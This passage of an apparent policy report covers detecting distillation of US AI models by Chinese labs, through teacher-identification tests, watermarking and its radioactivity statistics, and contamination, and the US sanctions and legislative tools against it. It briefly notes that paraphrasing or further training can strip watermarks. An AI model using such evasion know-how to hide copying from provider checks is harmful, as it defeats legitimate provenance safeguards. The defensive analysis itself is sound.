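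The method also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When the researchers hid R1's traces and used only its final answers, they never identified it as the teacher. The method is therefore unlikely to help outsiders when the suspected teacher is a closed model that hides its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic could still try the comparison on Kimi K3, because they have their own models' traces and Moonshot publishes the parameters of K3 and its predecessor. Only ByteDance can run the comparison on Seed's closed models, because the tester needs the student's probabilities for text the tester supplies.

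Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models with disputed histories. Using an older DeepSeek model for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top as possible teachers of DeepSeek-R1. R1 ranked first for Alibaba's later QwQ-32B, and R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview were the leading candidates for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers consider this last result, which would imply that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models, highly uncertain because the only older OpenAI model they could use for comparison was GPT-2 XL, which is far too old and too different. All these models may also share traits that go back to o1. The method assumes a single teacher and a single round of distillation at the end of training, which is probably rarely true of large developers' models.

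### Traces without a policy of distilling

A model can pick up another model's habits even if nobody at the lab decided to distil it. People post conversations with chatbots, and code and essays written by them, on the web, and a lab that collects web pages for pre-training collects these too. If enough pages contain a sentence like "I am ChatGPT, made by OpenAI", a model may repeat it. Public datasets are another source, since their makers often generate answers with a commercial model and don't always say so. A lab can also distil an open-weight model whose developer had distilled a closed one.

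Output from rival models can also enter training data through the people who write training examples. A contractor paid to write careful answers can save hours by asking ChatGPT. ByteDance seems to have worried about this, since its checks were partly meant to find out whether annotators had privately used GPT, according to the report that Pekingnology summarises.

Very little copied text may be enough to leave a trace. Rawat and colleagues saved versions of a student model during training, and their method identified the right teacher after just 32 examples. That student had only 1.5 billion parameters and saw only the teacher's text in that phase. A few thousand stray answers would be much harder to find in a large model's training data. Still, a positive result could come from a few annotators who broke the rules rather than from millions of queries.

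Some resemblances are harder to attribute to contamination. For example, hardly any of OpenAI's hidden reasoning traces should be on the web, so if a rival's model were unusually good at predicting them, stray web text would be a poor explanation. OpenAI would have to run that test itself or give the traces to someone it trusted.

### Watermarks that survive distillation

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider puts into its model's output so that it can recognise the text later. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, explain a common scheme:

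1. Before the model chooses each token, the software combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" one.
2. It slightly raises the model's internal scores for the green tokens, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.
3. To check a text, the owner of the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If each list holds half the vocabulary, ordinary text should come out about 50% green. Marked text has more.

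A student that trains on marked text picks up a faint version of the same preference, which researchers call "radioactivity". The owner can then give the student many different openings and measure how often its next token is green. If the student never learned from marked text, the result should be close to 50%, because the key has nothing to do with how it writes. Xu and colleagues give an upper limit on the probability of getting a result this high by chance:

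p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of openings, g the measured green share and γ the expected one. Suppose a student picks green tokens 52% of the time, when 50% is expected. With 1,000 openings, p is about 0.45, which is no evidence. With 10,000, it is about 0.0003. A faint mark can become strong evidence if the owner can query the student often enough, even if the student is a closed model.

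The mark must be strong enough for the student to learn without spoiling the teacher's answers. Xu and colleagues favour green tokens to which a stand-in student already assigns a high probability, since a real student will learn those more easily. They marked a 7-billion-parameter teacher's solutions to 7,473 school mathematics problems and trained smaller models on them. At the same level of teacher accuracy, the standard scheme gave a p-value of 0.09 and theirs gave 0.01. That is an improvement, but 0.01 is weak grounds for an accusation if an investigator tests dozens of models. The signal also faded as they mixed in more unmarked text.

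Watermarking a teacher model's reasoning traces does not seem to alert the copier. In *TextSeal*'s (2026) experiments, student models gained 10–15% on the same kind of mathematics problems, with no significant difference between those trained on watermarked and unwatermarked traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a way to add the watermark by rewriting the traces. One of its conditions is a limit on false alarms, which would matter most to an accused company. But a copier can counter a watermark without finding it. Rawat and colleagues cite research in which later training weakened or removed such watermarks, and they leave open what happens when a lab has a second model paraphrase the teacher's text.

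Watermarks are also vulnerable to contamination, because if a provider marks everything its model writes, marked text ends up on the web and in other companies' training data. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the traffic they suspect, mainly to protect quality for everyone else. Marking selectively also makes the evidence better. A provider could use a separate key for one suspicious group of accounts, and if that mark later appeared in a lab's model, it would connect those accounts' records to the model's training. I know of no stronger evidence a provider could produce without help from inside the lab.

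### Bessent's claim to have found watermarks

On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that "we are finding watermarks" of American language models on "many of the Chinese models", MeriTalk reports. If Bessent meant statistical watermarks with a low rate of false alarms, the watermarks would be much better evidence than anything the government had released by then. But in MeriTalk's account, Bessent didn't name a model, a test or a company that had placed a watermark. The September advisory's entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't mention a watermark test either.

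Bessent may have been using the word in a looser sense. Officials could have seen a Chinese model call itself Claude, which is the kind of sign Lee and colleagues measured, but web text can also cause this. They could also have seen an accidental trace like the one Rawat and colleagues found in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which use unusual Unicode characters (symbols outside the basic English set) more often than other models do. Models trained on o1's outputs pick up the same pattern. The researchers measured how much worse a model predicts o1's text when they replace those characters with plain codes. The gap was 0.937 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.057 to 0.073 for four models the researchers had trained on o1's outputs. It was mostly near zero for models they did not expect to have learned from o1, although one of Google's Gemma models reached 0.037.

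The number is striking, but the researchers used only 100 test questions and call the measure a cue rather than standalone evidence. A politician could reasonably call the result a watermark of an American model in a Chinese one, but nobody put it there on purpose, so there is no secret key to rule out coincidence. Text from o1 could also have reached DeepSeek indirectly.

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) explains that watermarks inside a model's parameters do not normally pass through distillation, since the student model copies no parameters. If officials had found such a watermark in a Chinese model, it would suggest that someone had stolen the American model itself. Bessent described the theft as distillation, so the remark probably did not refer to this kind of watermark.

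The government's silence is defensible, because a provider that published its watermark test would help labs filter out marked text. But the provider could let an independent laboratory run the test and publish only the result, which would reveal much less. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also imprecise about other details in the interview. He spoke of "hundreds of millions of hits" on American models, while the campaigns Anthropic had described by then add up to about 45 million exchanges. A "hit" may be smaller than an exchange, or the government may have counted traffic that no company had disclosed.

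### Insiders, Nvidia's objection and the Reuters review

The day after Bessent's interview, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and switched between ways of reaching them to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). A provider could notice the switching in its logs, but it could not see a platform on Moonshot's own computers. Kratsios must therefore have had an inside source or intercepted material, or have inferred the platform from the traffic, but he did not say which.

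*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI researchers complained about the missing evidence and that some called the accusation "reckless". A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only on July 1. Neither the joke nor the Chinese ministry's argument from release dates accounts for distilled data added late in training. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, about a thousand examples from a strong teacher raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 39.8 to 53.4. A frontier model would need far more data and would probably gain less, but doing this in two weeks is not obviously impossible.

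Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed about policy, not about the evidence, although some coverage presented him as another doubter. Stan (2026), in *White House*, set his views against the accusation. Huang wanted the United States to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Asked by Axios whether American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models, he answered "absolutely", according to TechNews' *黃仁勳：美國應允許企業使用中國開源模型* (2026). A week later he again defended open-weight models while Washington considered restrictions, as Hess (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models*. These views are compatible with believing that Moonshot had distilled Claude.

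The best public evidence of actual training comes from the people who did it. On November 17, 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that distillation in China had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Several of the papers describe the procedure in detail:

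- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.
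- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such work.

An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

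These papers settle questions that account records leave open, because their authors name the teacher model, the student model and the data. But a research project with 10,750 examples is far smaller than the campaigns that Anthropic describes, and a paper by Alibaba researchers about smaller Qwen models does not establish how the company trained its flagship. The researchers also had little to hide, since distillation is not illegal, as Reuters points out, whereas a lab that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts would be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

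Reuters names Alibaba and Meituan in describing these corporate papers, but not ByteDance. The omission is slightly encouraging for ByteDance, but the review searched for examples of distillation and did not audit each company. Reuters' sources also disagree about how much distillation matters, as Toner and the intelligence agencies do. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors.

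### How much a clean result is worth

ByteDance's position is harder to prove than an accuser's, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a company distilled a rival's model, but no single test can show that it never did.

Suppose that half of 1,000 models are distilled, and that a test flags 90% of the distilled models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These figures are invented and probably overstate the test's accuracy. The test would miss 50 of the 500 distilled models and correctly clear 450 of the other 500. Of the 500 models that pass, 50 would be distilled, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being distilled.

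The chance that a model was distilled despite a clean result depends heavily on the starting odds. If 800 of the 1,000 models are distilled, the test misses 80 of them and clears 180 of the other 200, so about 31% of the 260 cleared models are distilled. A pass will therefore not much reassure someone who believes that nearly every lab distils. With even starting odds, a second clean result would reduce the chance from 10% to about 1%, but only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. A lab that paraphrased its teacher model's answers might defeat both.

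Real tests can be much worse than this. When the teacher was Llama 3.3, which writes no long reasoning traces, Rawat and colleagues' test detected only one of seven students, with no false alarms. If distillation was as likely as not before the test, a clean result at those rates would still leave a 46% chance of it. Seven students are too few for a precise figure, but such a test would clear almost any model, distilled or not. Each test also covers only the teachers that the tester thought to include, while ByteDance's reported rule covers every competitor's model.

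### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor would have to start with a full record of the data used at every stage of training, including purchased datasets and contractors' work. The record would have to show where each part came from, and the auditor would need permission to pick samples without warning. The auditor would also need the company's outgoing traffic and spending records, including API accounts, cloud bills and payments to resellers. A list of accounts would not be enough, because ByteDance is a huge company whose staff have many ordinary reasons to use AI tools. The auditor would need to trace whether any outputs reached Seed.

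Records can be incomplete or false, so the auditor would have to check them against the model. With saved versions from successive stages of training, and full access to their probabilities, the auditor could run Rawat and colleagues' comparison properly. The auditor might also be able to repeat a short stretch of training from one saved version and check whether the listed data produces the next. Interviews with engineers and annotators could uncover things nobody wrote down.

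The auditor would need account records, private reasoning traces and any watermark keys from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as training data from ByteDance. All four companies would have to trust the same auditor with this material. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a breach. A rule against any use of rivals' outputs might cover both a lab that bought 20,000 Claude accounts and one that unknowingly bought a dataset containing some ChatGPT answers, even though they did different things.

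With all of this, an auditor could report that a particular model's training records contained no known outputs from rival models, and that tests with a stated rate of missed cases also found none. The auditor would have to repeat the work for the next model.

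## The sanctions threatened in July 2026 and the powers behind them

The US government can punish a foreign company on much weaker evidence than an auditor would want, and how much weaker depends on the power it uses. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI developers with the Entity List and "sanctions". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may receive US-controlled goods and technology only under licence. A Treasury Secretary who threatens "sanctions" usually means blocking sanctions, which freeze a party's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it.

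### What Bessent said

Bessent made the first threat on July 21, in the Fox Business interview where he claimed to have found watermarks. He said the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft", and that if overseas models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", according to HSToday's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. PYMNTS's *US Threatens Sanctions on China Over Alleged AI Model Theft* reports that he said the technical term for this theft was "distillation". Neither outlet quotes him naming a law that would give Treasury this ability.

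The threat was narrower than some people had expected. Axios had reported a day earlier that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open-source models, but officials distanced themselves from that report, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

Bessent was more careful on July 22. In a post on X that Axios quotes, he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese firms that carry out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft". The post implies that some distillation does not cross the line, although on television he had used the word to mean the theft itself. The White House memorandum of April had drawn a similar distinction.

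Bessent mentioned the Entity List in his post but cited no statute or executive order as authority for the sanctions. He also didn't commit the government to acting, since a penalty can remain an option indefinitely. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had added no company to the list over distillation by mid-October.

### Who decides on a listing, and on what grounds

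Bessent cannot put a company on the Entity List himself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the list, but the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee consists of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with Treasury joining "where appropriate". Any member can propose a name, and the committee normally votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal.

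Adding a company to the list takes a majority vote and removing one takes a unanimous vote, so when four departments vote, three can list a company and any one can then block its removal. A department that loses a vote can appeal to two higher bodies and finally to the president. The same voting rules applied in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*.

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets the legal standard. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. It does not have to prove that the company stole anything, broke any law or knew it was doing wrong.

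The regulation gives five examples of such activities, including support for terrorism and obstruction of official checks on how a buyer uses American goods. None concerns intellectual property, but the examples are only illustrative. When BIS introduced this standard, it explained in the Federal Register (2008) that the activities "need not involve items" subject to the export rules. A lab could therefore be added to the Entity List for querying Claude through fake accounts, even if it never bought a controlled chip. Commerce listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025 over its role in China's military modernisation, which is unrelated to distillation.

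Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls the threshold relatively low and argues that the public record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets it. That seems right, because account records that tie a named lab to thousands of fraudulent accounts are specific facts, even if nobody outside the lab can show what it trained using them. The committee would still have to judge that this conduct harms national security, but the regulation leaves that policy judgement to the officials.

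The standard can also cover a company that nobody has accused, because the committee can act on the risk of future conduct. Under the regulation, that risk can come from circumstances outside the company's control, and the example given is a government that persistently refuses to cooperate with American inspections.

### What a listing cuts off

Once a company is on the list, suppliers need a licence to send it the items its entry specifies, which can include all goods, software and technical information subject to the Export Administration Regulations. The licence requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within a single country. Some entries have footnotes that extend it to certain products made abroad, which can matter to an AI company because factories outside the United States make most advanced AI chips.

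Each entry also sets a policy for reviewing licence applications. Just Security recommends a presumption of denial for the three labs. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming denial. The kind of listing Just Security proposes would override that easing for the listed company.

A listing controls what suppliers send to the listed company. It does not freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from using its products. Axios wrote that a listing would effectively cut off American access to Chinese models without a licence, but the regulation does not control what Americans download from the company. Some American businesses might still stop using the models, out of caution or because a customer objected.

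It is also unclear whether a listing would stop the company from using an American model through an API. § 744.11 covers the export, re-export or transfer of an "item", and it does not mention APIs or remote use. An API call transfers only text. Sending a listed company text that includes controlled technical information, such as details of a chip-making process, would require a licence, but an ordinary answer to a mathematics problem is much harder to fit under the rule.

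BIS has treated remote use as a separate problem. On November 15, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, including those in third countries' data centres. The announcement concerns remote use of computing power, not queries to a finished model. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, so a listing would hurt a lab mainly by limiting its supply of chips. It would do little to block the access the lab had used for distillation.

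Subsidiaries are another gap. BIS published a rule in September 2025 that would automatically extend a listing to affiliates at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The regulations add the listed owners' shares together, so the rule would cover a lab owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

But BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, listing a Chinese parent company does not automatically cover its subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. Just Security cites research by Kharon, a risk intelligence firm, which found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

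### Blocking sanctions under the cyber order

Blocking sanctions are much more severe. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president freeze foreign-owned property after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. An executive order then sets the criteria, and Treasury applies them to particular companies and people.

A blocked AI developer could not buy from American chip or cloud companies, sell to American customers, or use an American bank. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) treats companies as blocked if blocked parties own at least half of them, so these sanctions do not have the Entity List's gap for subsidiaries. Foreign banks and suppliers often avoid blocked companies too, because they do not want to lose access to the American market.

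Bessent would not need a new law or emergency declaration to use this power. President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity in Executive Order 13694 in 2015, and that order is still in force. The order originally applied to "significant" misappropriation of trade secrets and a few other kinds of information (Federal Register, 2015). A separate clause covered companies that used stolen trade secrets "knowing they have been misappropriated" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016).

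President Biden broadened these criteria in January 2025. The version of the order that OFAC publishes covers "intellectual property" and "proprietary or business confidential information", and no longer mentions trade secrets. In June 2025, President Trump's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025) kept this wording but limited the sanctions to foreign persons. The Treasury Secretary makes each finding in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of State.

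Three of the order's clauses could apply to distillation:

- Treasury can block a foreign company for cyber-enabled activity from abroad that causes a misappropriation of intellectual property or confidential business information for commercial advantage. This clause does not mention knowledge.
- It can block a foreign company that receives or uses such information commercially, but only if the company knows that someone misappropriated it by cyber-enabled means.
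- It can block a foreign company for gaining, or trying to gain, unauthorised access to an American's computers. Here Treasury does not have to show that the company took any intellectual property.

In each case the conduct must also have materially contributed to, or be reasonably likely to cause, a threat to national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) notes that the January 2025 changes removed the limit to "significant" events. That is mostly true, but the clause on unauthorised access still requires a "significant threat".

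Suppose a lab obtains a million Claude answers from a data broker. Treasury would first have to conclude that the answers were intellectual property or confidential information, and that someone had misappropriated them. If the lab directed the broker to open fake accounts, Treasury could treat the lab and the broker as responsible for the misappropriation. If the broker collected the answers on its own initiative and the lab only bought them, Treasury would also have to find that the lab knew where they came from.

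The order also covers attempts at such conduct and people who give it material support, which could include resellers. Senior executives and directors of a responsible company can be sanctioned too.

Just Security says the existing order "might reach this conduct" but favors a new emergency declaration written for AI. The new order could include intermediate penalties, such as a ban on renting American cloud computing to listed labs, or sanctions on the executives and resellers behind a particular campaign. The government would block a whole lab only if these failed. Just Security favors starting with the lesser penalties partly because China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and partly because a threat loses its force once it is carried out.

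### The 2022 law against trade-secret theft

Congress created a more specific power in the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, which President Biden signed in January 2023. The Act requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year on foreign persons who have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. The theft must have happened after the Act became law. It must also have materially contributed to a significant threat to the United States, or be reasonably likely to result in one.

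The Act's knowledge requirement is easier to meet than the cyber order's, because its definition of "knowingly" includes cases in which a company "should have known". A lab that bought a suspiciously cheap set of expert answers without asking who had written them might not be able to plead ignorance. But the Act protects less than the order does, because it covers only significant theft of trade secrets.

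If the president names a company in the report, the president must impose at least five of twelve penalties. The twelve include blocking sanctions, an Entity List designation, a ban on American investment and limits on bank loans. The president must also name the company's chief executive and directors. The Act then requires freezing the American assets of those who are not US nationals and barring them from entering the country. The president can waive any of these requirements in the national interest but must explain the waiver to Congress. The Act's sanctions provisions expire in January 2030.

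Lawyers saw early on that much would depend on how the government interpreted the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Open Questions Add Uncertainty to Scope and Impact* (2023) warned clients that the Act left many crucial issues open. Just Security advises against starting with the Act because whether a model's outputs qualify as trade secrets is a "novel question".

### Can a model's answers be trade secrets?

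The 2022 Act uses the definition of a trade secret in section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because other people do not know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means.

A single answer from Claude is unlikely to meet this test, because Anthropic sends it to a paying customer, who can show it to colleagues or publish it. OpenAI's terms have long assigned its rights in an answer to the user who asked for it, which makes it harder to argue that the answer is OpenAI's secret. A model's parameters are a much more plausible secret, but a lab that distils the model never obtains them.

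American developers could argue that the secret lies in the collection of answers, not in any one answer. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit accepted a version of this argument in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). A company offered the public free life insurance quotes from a secret database, and a competitor used a bot to collect millions of them. The court held that even though each quote was publicly available, taking enough of them could still amount to misappropriating the database.

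The comparison with distillation is imperfect. Each quote was a piece of the database, so enough quotes reproduced part of it. Claude's answers are not pieces of its parameters, and a student model trained on them learns similar behavior with different parameters. But repeated sampling can reveal the probabilities a provider deliberately withholds, and a judge might see those as the secret.

Hidden reasoning traces are the strongest basis for a trade-secret claim, because OpenAI has clearly tried to keep them secret. Trade-secret law therefore fits the extraction campaign that OpenAI reported in September much better than the collection of millions of ordinary answers. Moonshot could still argue that OpenAI did not protect the traces well if a clever prompt can extract them.

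A trade-secret owner also has to show that the other party acted wrongly. For civil claims, section 1839 excludes reverse engineering from "improper means", and a lab could argue that distillation is like buying a competitor's product and studying how it works. But the section counts misrepresentation as improper, so a lab that opened accounts under false names would have trouble making that argument.

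### Is a breach of the terms of use theft?

Toner described the labs' conduct as a breach of contract, which is not normally theft. Even some people who want a harsher response seem to accept that such breaches are not clearly criminal under current law. According to Just Security, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress in May 2025 that it should develop "new statutory tools to criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service".

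Just Security argues that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may apply more directly than trade-secret law because the labs used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. But the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people do not exceed their authorised access just because they use information they are allowed to see for a forbidden purpose. By that reasoning, a customer with a legitimate account who trains a competing model on the answers has broken a contract but has not violated the Act.

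A lab that returns after a ban is in a weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that violating a website's terms was not enough by itself for liability, but that the defendant was liable because it kept accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook had expressly told it to stop. Anthropic says that when it banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. If it can also show that the lab knew of the bans, the conduct looks more like unauthorised access than a breach of terms.

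The strength of Treasury's case would therefore depend on the facts of each campaign. Treasury would have a reasonable case under the cyber order's access clause against a lab that kept returning under false names, but a weaker one against a company whose employees had ordinary accounts and ignored the terms on competing models. American courts usually defer to the government on national security sanctions, so Treasury could win with a weaker argument than a private plaintiff would need.

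Bessent's "IP theft" condition is stricter than the requirements for the Entity List, one of his own tools. If the administration kept to his wording, it would have to decide whether a model's answer is intellectual property and whether anybody stole it. The committee can put a company on the Entity List without deciding either question. But Bessent set the condition in a post on X, and no company could enforce it in court.

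### Bills in Congress

Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by defining the offence. U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would define it. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the bill in the House on April 15 with John Moolenaar. A draft directed the government to identify entities in China and Russia that use improper methods to query and copy American models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

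The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign entities of concern that were running "model extraction attacks" or selling fraudulent access to accounts, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*. The government would also have to count the attacks of the previous two calendar years. It would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and the companies on it could face Entity List designations and blocking sanctions, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. A company could stay on the public list for up to five years. LegisLetter says the State Department would be responsible for that list, while IAPS describes the Commerce Department as leading the process. The accounts may differ because the committee amended the text.

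The bill protects only closed American models, so it would not penalise a company for distilling an open-weight model or one of its own. It also describes distillation practices that "adhere to the terms of service" as a legitimate research method, "fundamentally distinct" from extraction attacks.

That is of little use to a Chinese developer that wants to learn from Claude, since Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies. The other exceptions that LegisLetter lists are for humanitarian goods, obligations to the United Nations, and authorised intelligence, law enforcement and national security work. None of them exempts a company for having an internal rule against distillation. A company that followed such a rule would have to rely on the simpler defence that it had carried out no attack.

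Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, agrees that large-scale extraction threatens national security and calls the bill a strong starting point. But she wants targeted changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research or slow American innovation. A loose definition could discourage such research, because researchers also send models many systematic prompts, for instance to test their safety.

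The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on April 22. It had not become law by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it. If Congress does not act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on countering foreign distillation attacks. It would also bring companies together to work on cyber defence, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The guidance might help Anthropic or OpenAI detect a campaign, but it would not itself punish the lab responsible.

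### The tools compared

| Tool | Finding required | Consequence for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Theft and knowledge are not required. | Suppliers need a licence to send it the chips, software and technology its entry specifies. Americans can still use its models. |
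| Cyber order: misappropriation | Cyber-enabled misappropriation of intellectual property or confidential business information, and a resulting threat to the United States. The clause does not mention knowledge. | Frozen US assets and a ban on dealings with Americans, including for companies it owns at least half of. |
| Cyber order: receipt or use | Commercial receipt or use of such information, knowing that someone misappropriated it, and a resulting threat. | The same. |
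| Cyber order: unauthorised access | Actual or attempted unauthorised access to an American's computers, and a significant threat. | The same. |
| 2022 trade-secret Act | Significant theft of trade secrets that the company took part in or benefited from, and knew or should have known about, and a significant threat. | At least five of twelve penalties, which may include blocking and an Entity List designation. Asset freezes and entry bans for its chief executive and directors. |
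| H.R. 8283 (not yet law) | A model extraction attack on a closed American model. | A place on a public list of attackers, with a possible Entity List designation and blocking sanctions. |

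## What Washington has done with those powers so far

Five weeks before Bessent threatened Chinese AI developers with the Entity List, Reuters reported that the government was holding back listings of more than 100 Chinese companies. The interagency committee that decides on listings had approved them in 2025. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the companies included DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, and the Trump administration had held off because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing.

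### The listings withheld in June

Reuters relied on unnamed sources for this. According to 齐 (2026), in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*, BIS did not answer Reuters' questions directly and said only that it routinely uses many tools, including the Entity List. Two of the sources said the committee had approved adding AI model developers to the list, as well as makers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so DeepSeek may not have been the only AI developer among them.

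The government's stated case against DeepSeek concerned support for China's military and intelligence operations, not distillation. Stan cites a senior State Department official who made that accusation in 2025. The committee also voted before Anthropic published its figures in February 2026. One source in the Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald said other companies were due for listing because they had supplied Russian drones that turned up in Poland in September 2025. If the administration was willing to leave those companies off the list, its restraint probably had little to do with doubts about the distillation evidence.

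The pause affected the whole list. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, Koren and Spicher (2026) found that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. Between October 2025 and June 26, 2026, it added none, the longest gap since 2008. At the earlier pace, BIS would have made about seven rounds of additions in those eight months.

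BIS kept enforcing the existing entries. Six of its seven export enforcement actions in 2026 up to that point were for Entity List violations. But a list that stops growing becomes less useful, because companies change their names and find new intermediaries. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 to add the company's new names.

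### No public designation for distillation

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Washington had put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, or imposed blocking sanctions on one, for distillation. Zhou had found no such listing by mid-October, and BIS made its November listings on other grounds.

On November 23, BIS added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything subject to the export regulations, and BIS will refuse licences by default. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba itself is not listed. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips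 to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had happened. The stated ground was not distillation, although Anthropic had accused Alibaba in June of the largest known distillation campaign.

The committee could act against a lab over distillation because of the same kind of risk. At least for the Entity List, the remaining decision is therefore more political than legal.

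Some Chinese AI developers are on other American lists. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025 over military links. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, the 1260H List, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). The Pentagon cannot sign contracts directly with companies on that list, and from June 30, 2027, it cannot buy goods or services they produce. The list does not freeze assets or stop chip exports. It also does not correspond to the distillation accusations, which do not include Baidu or Tencent.

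### Why Washington held back

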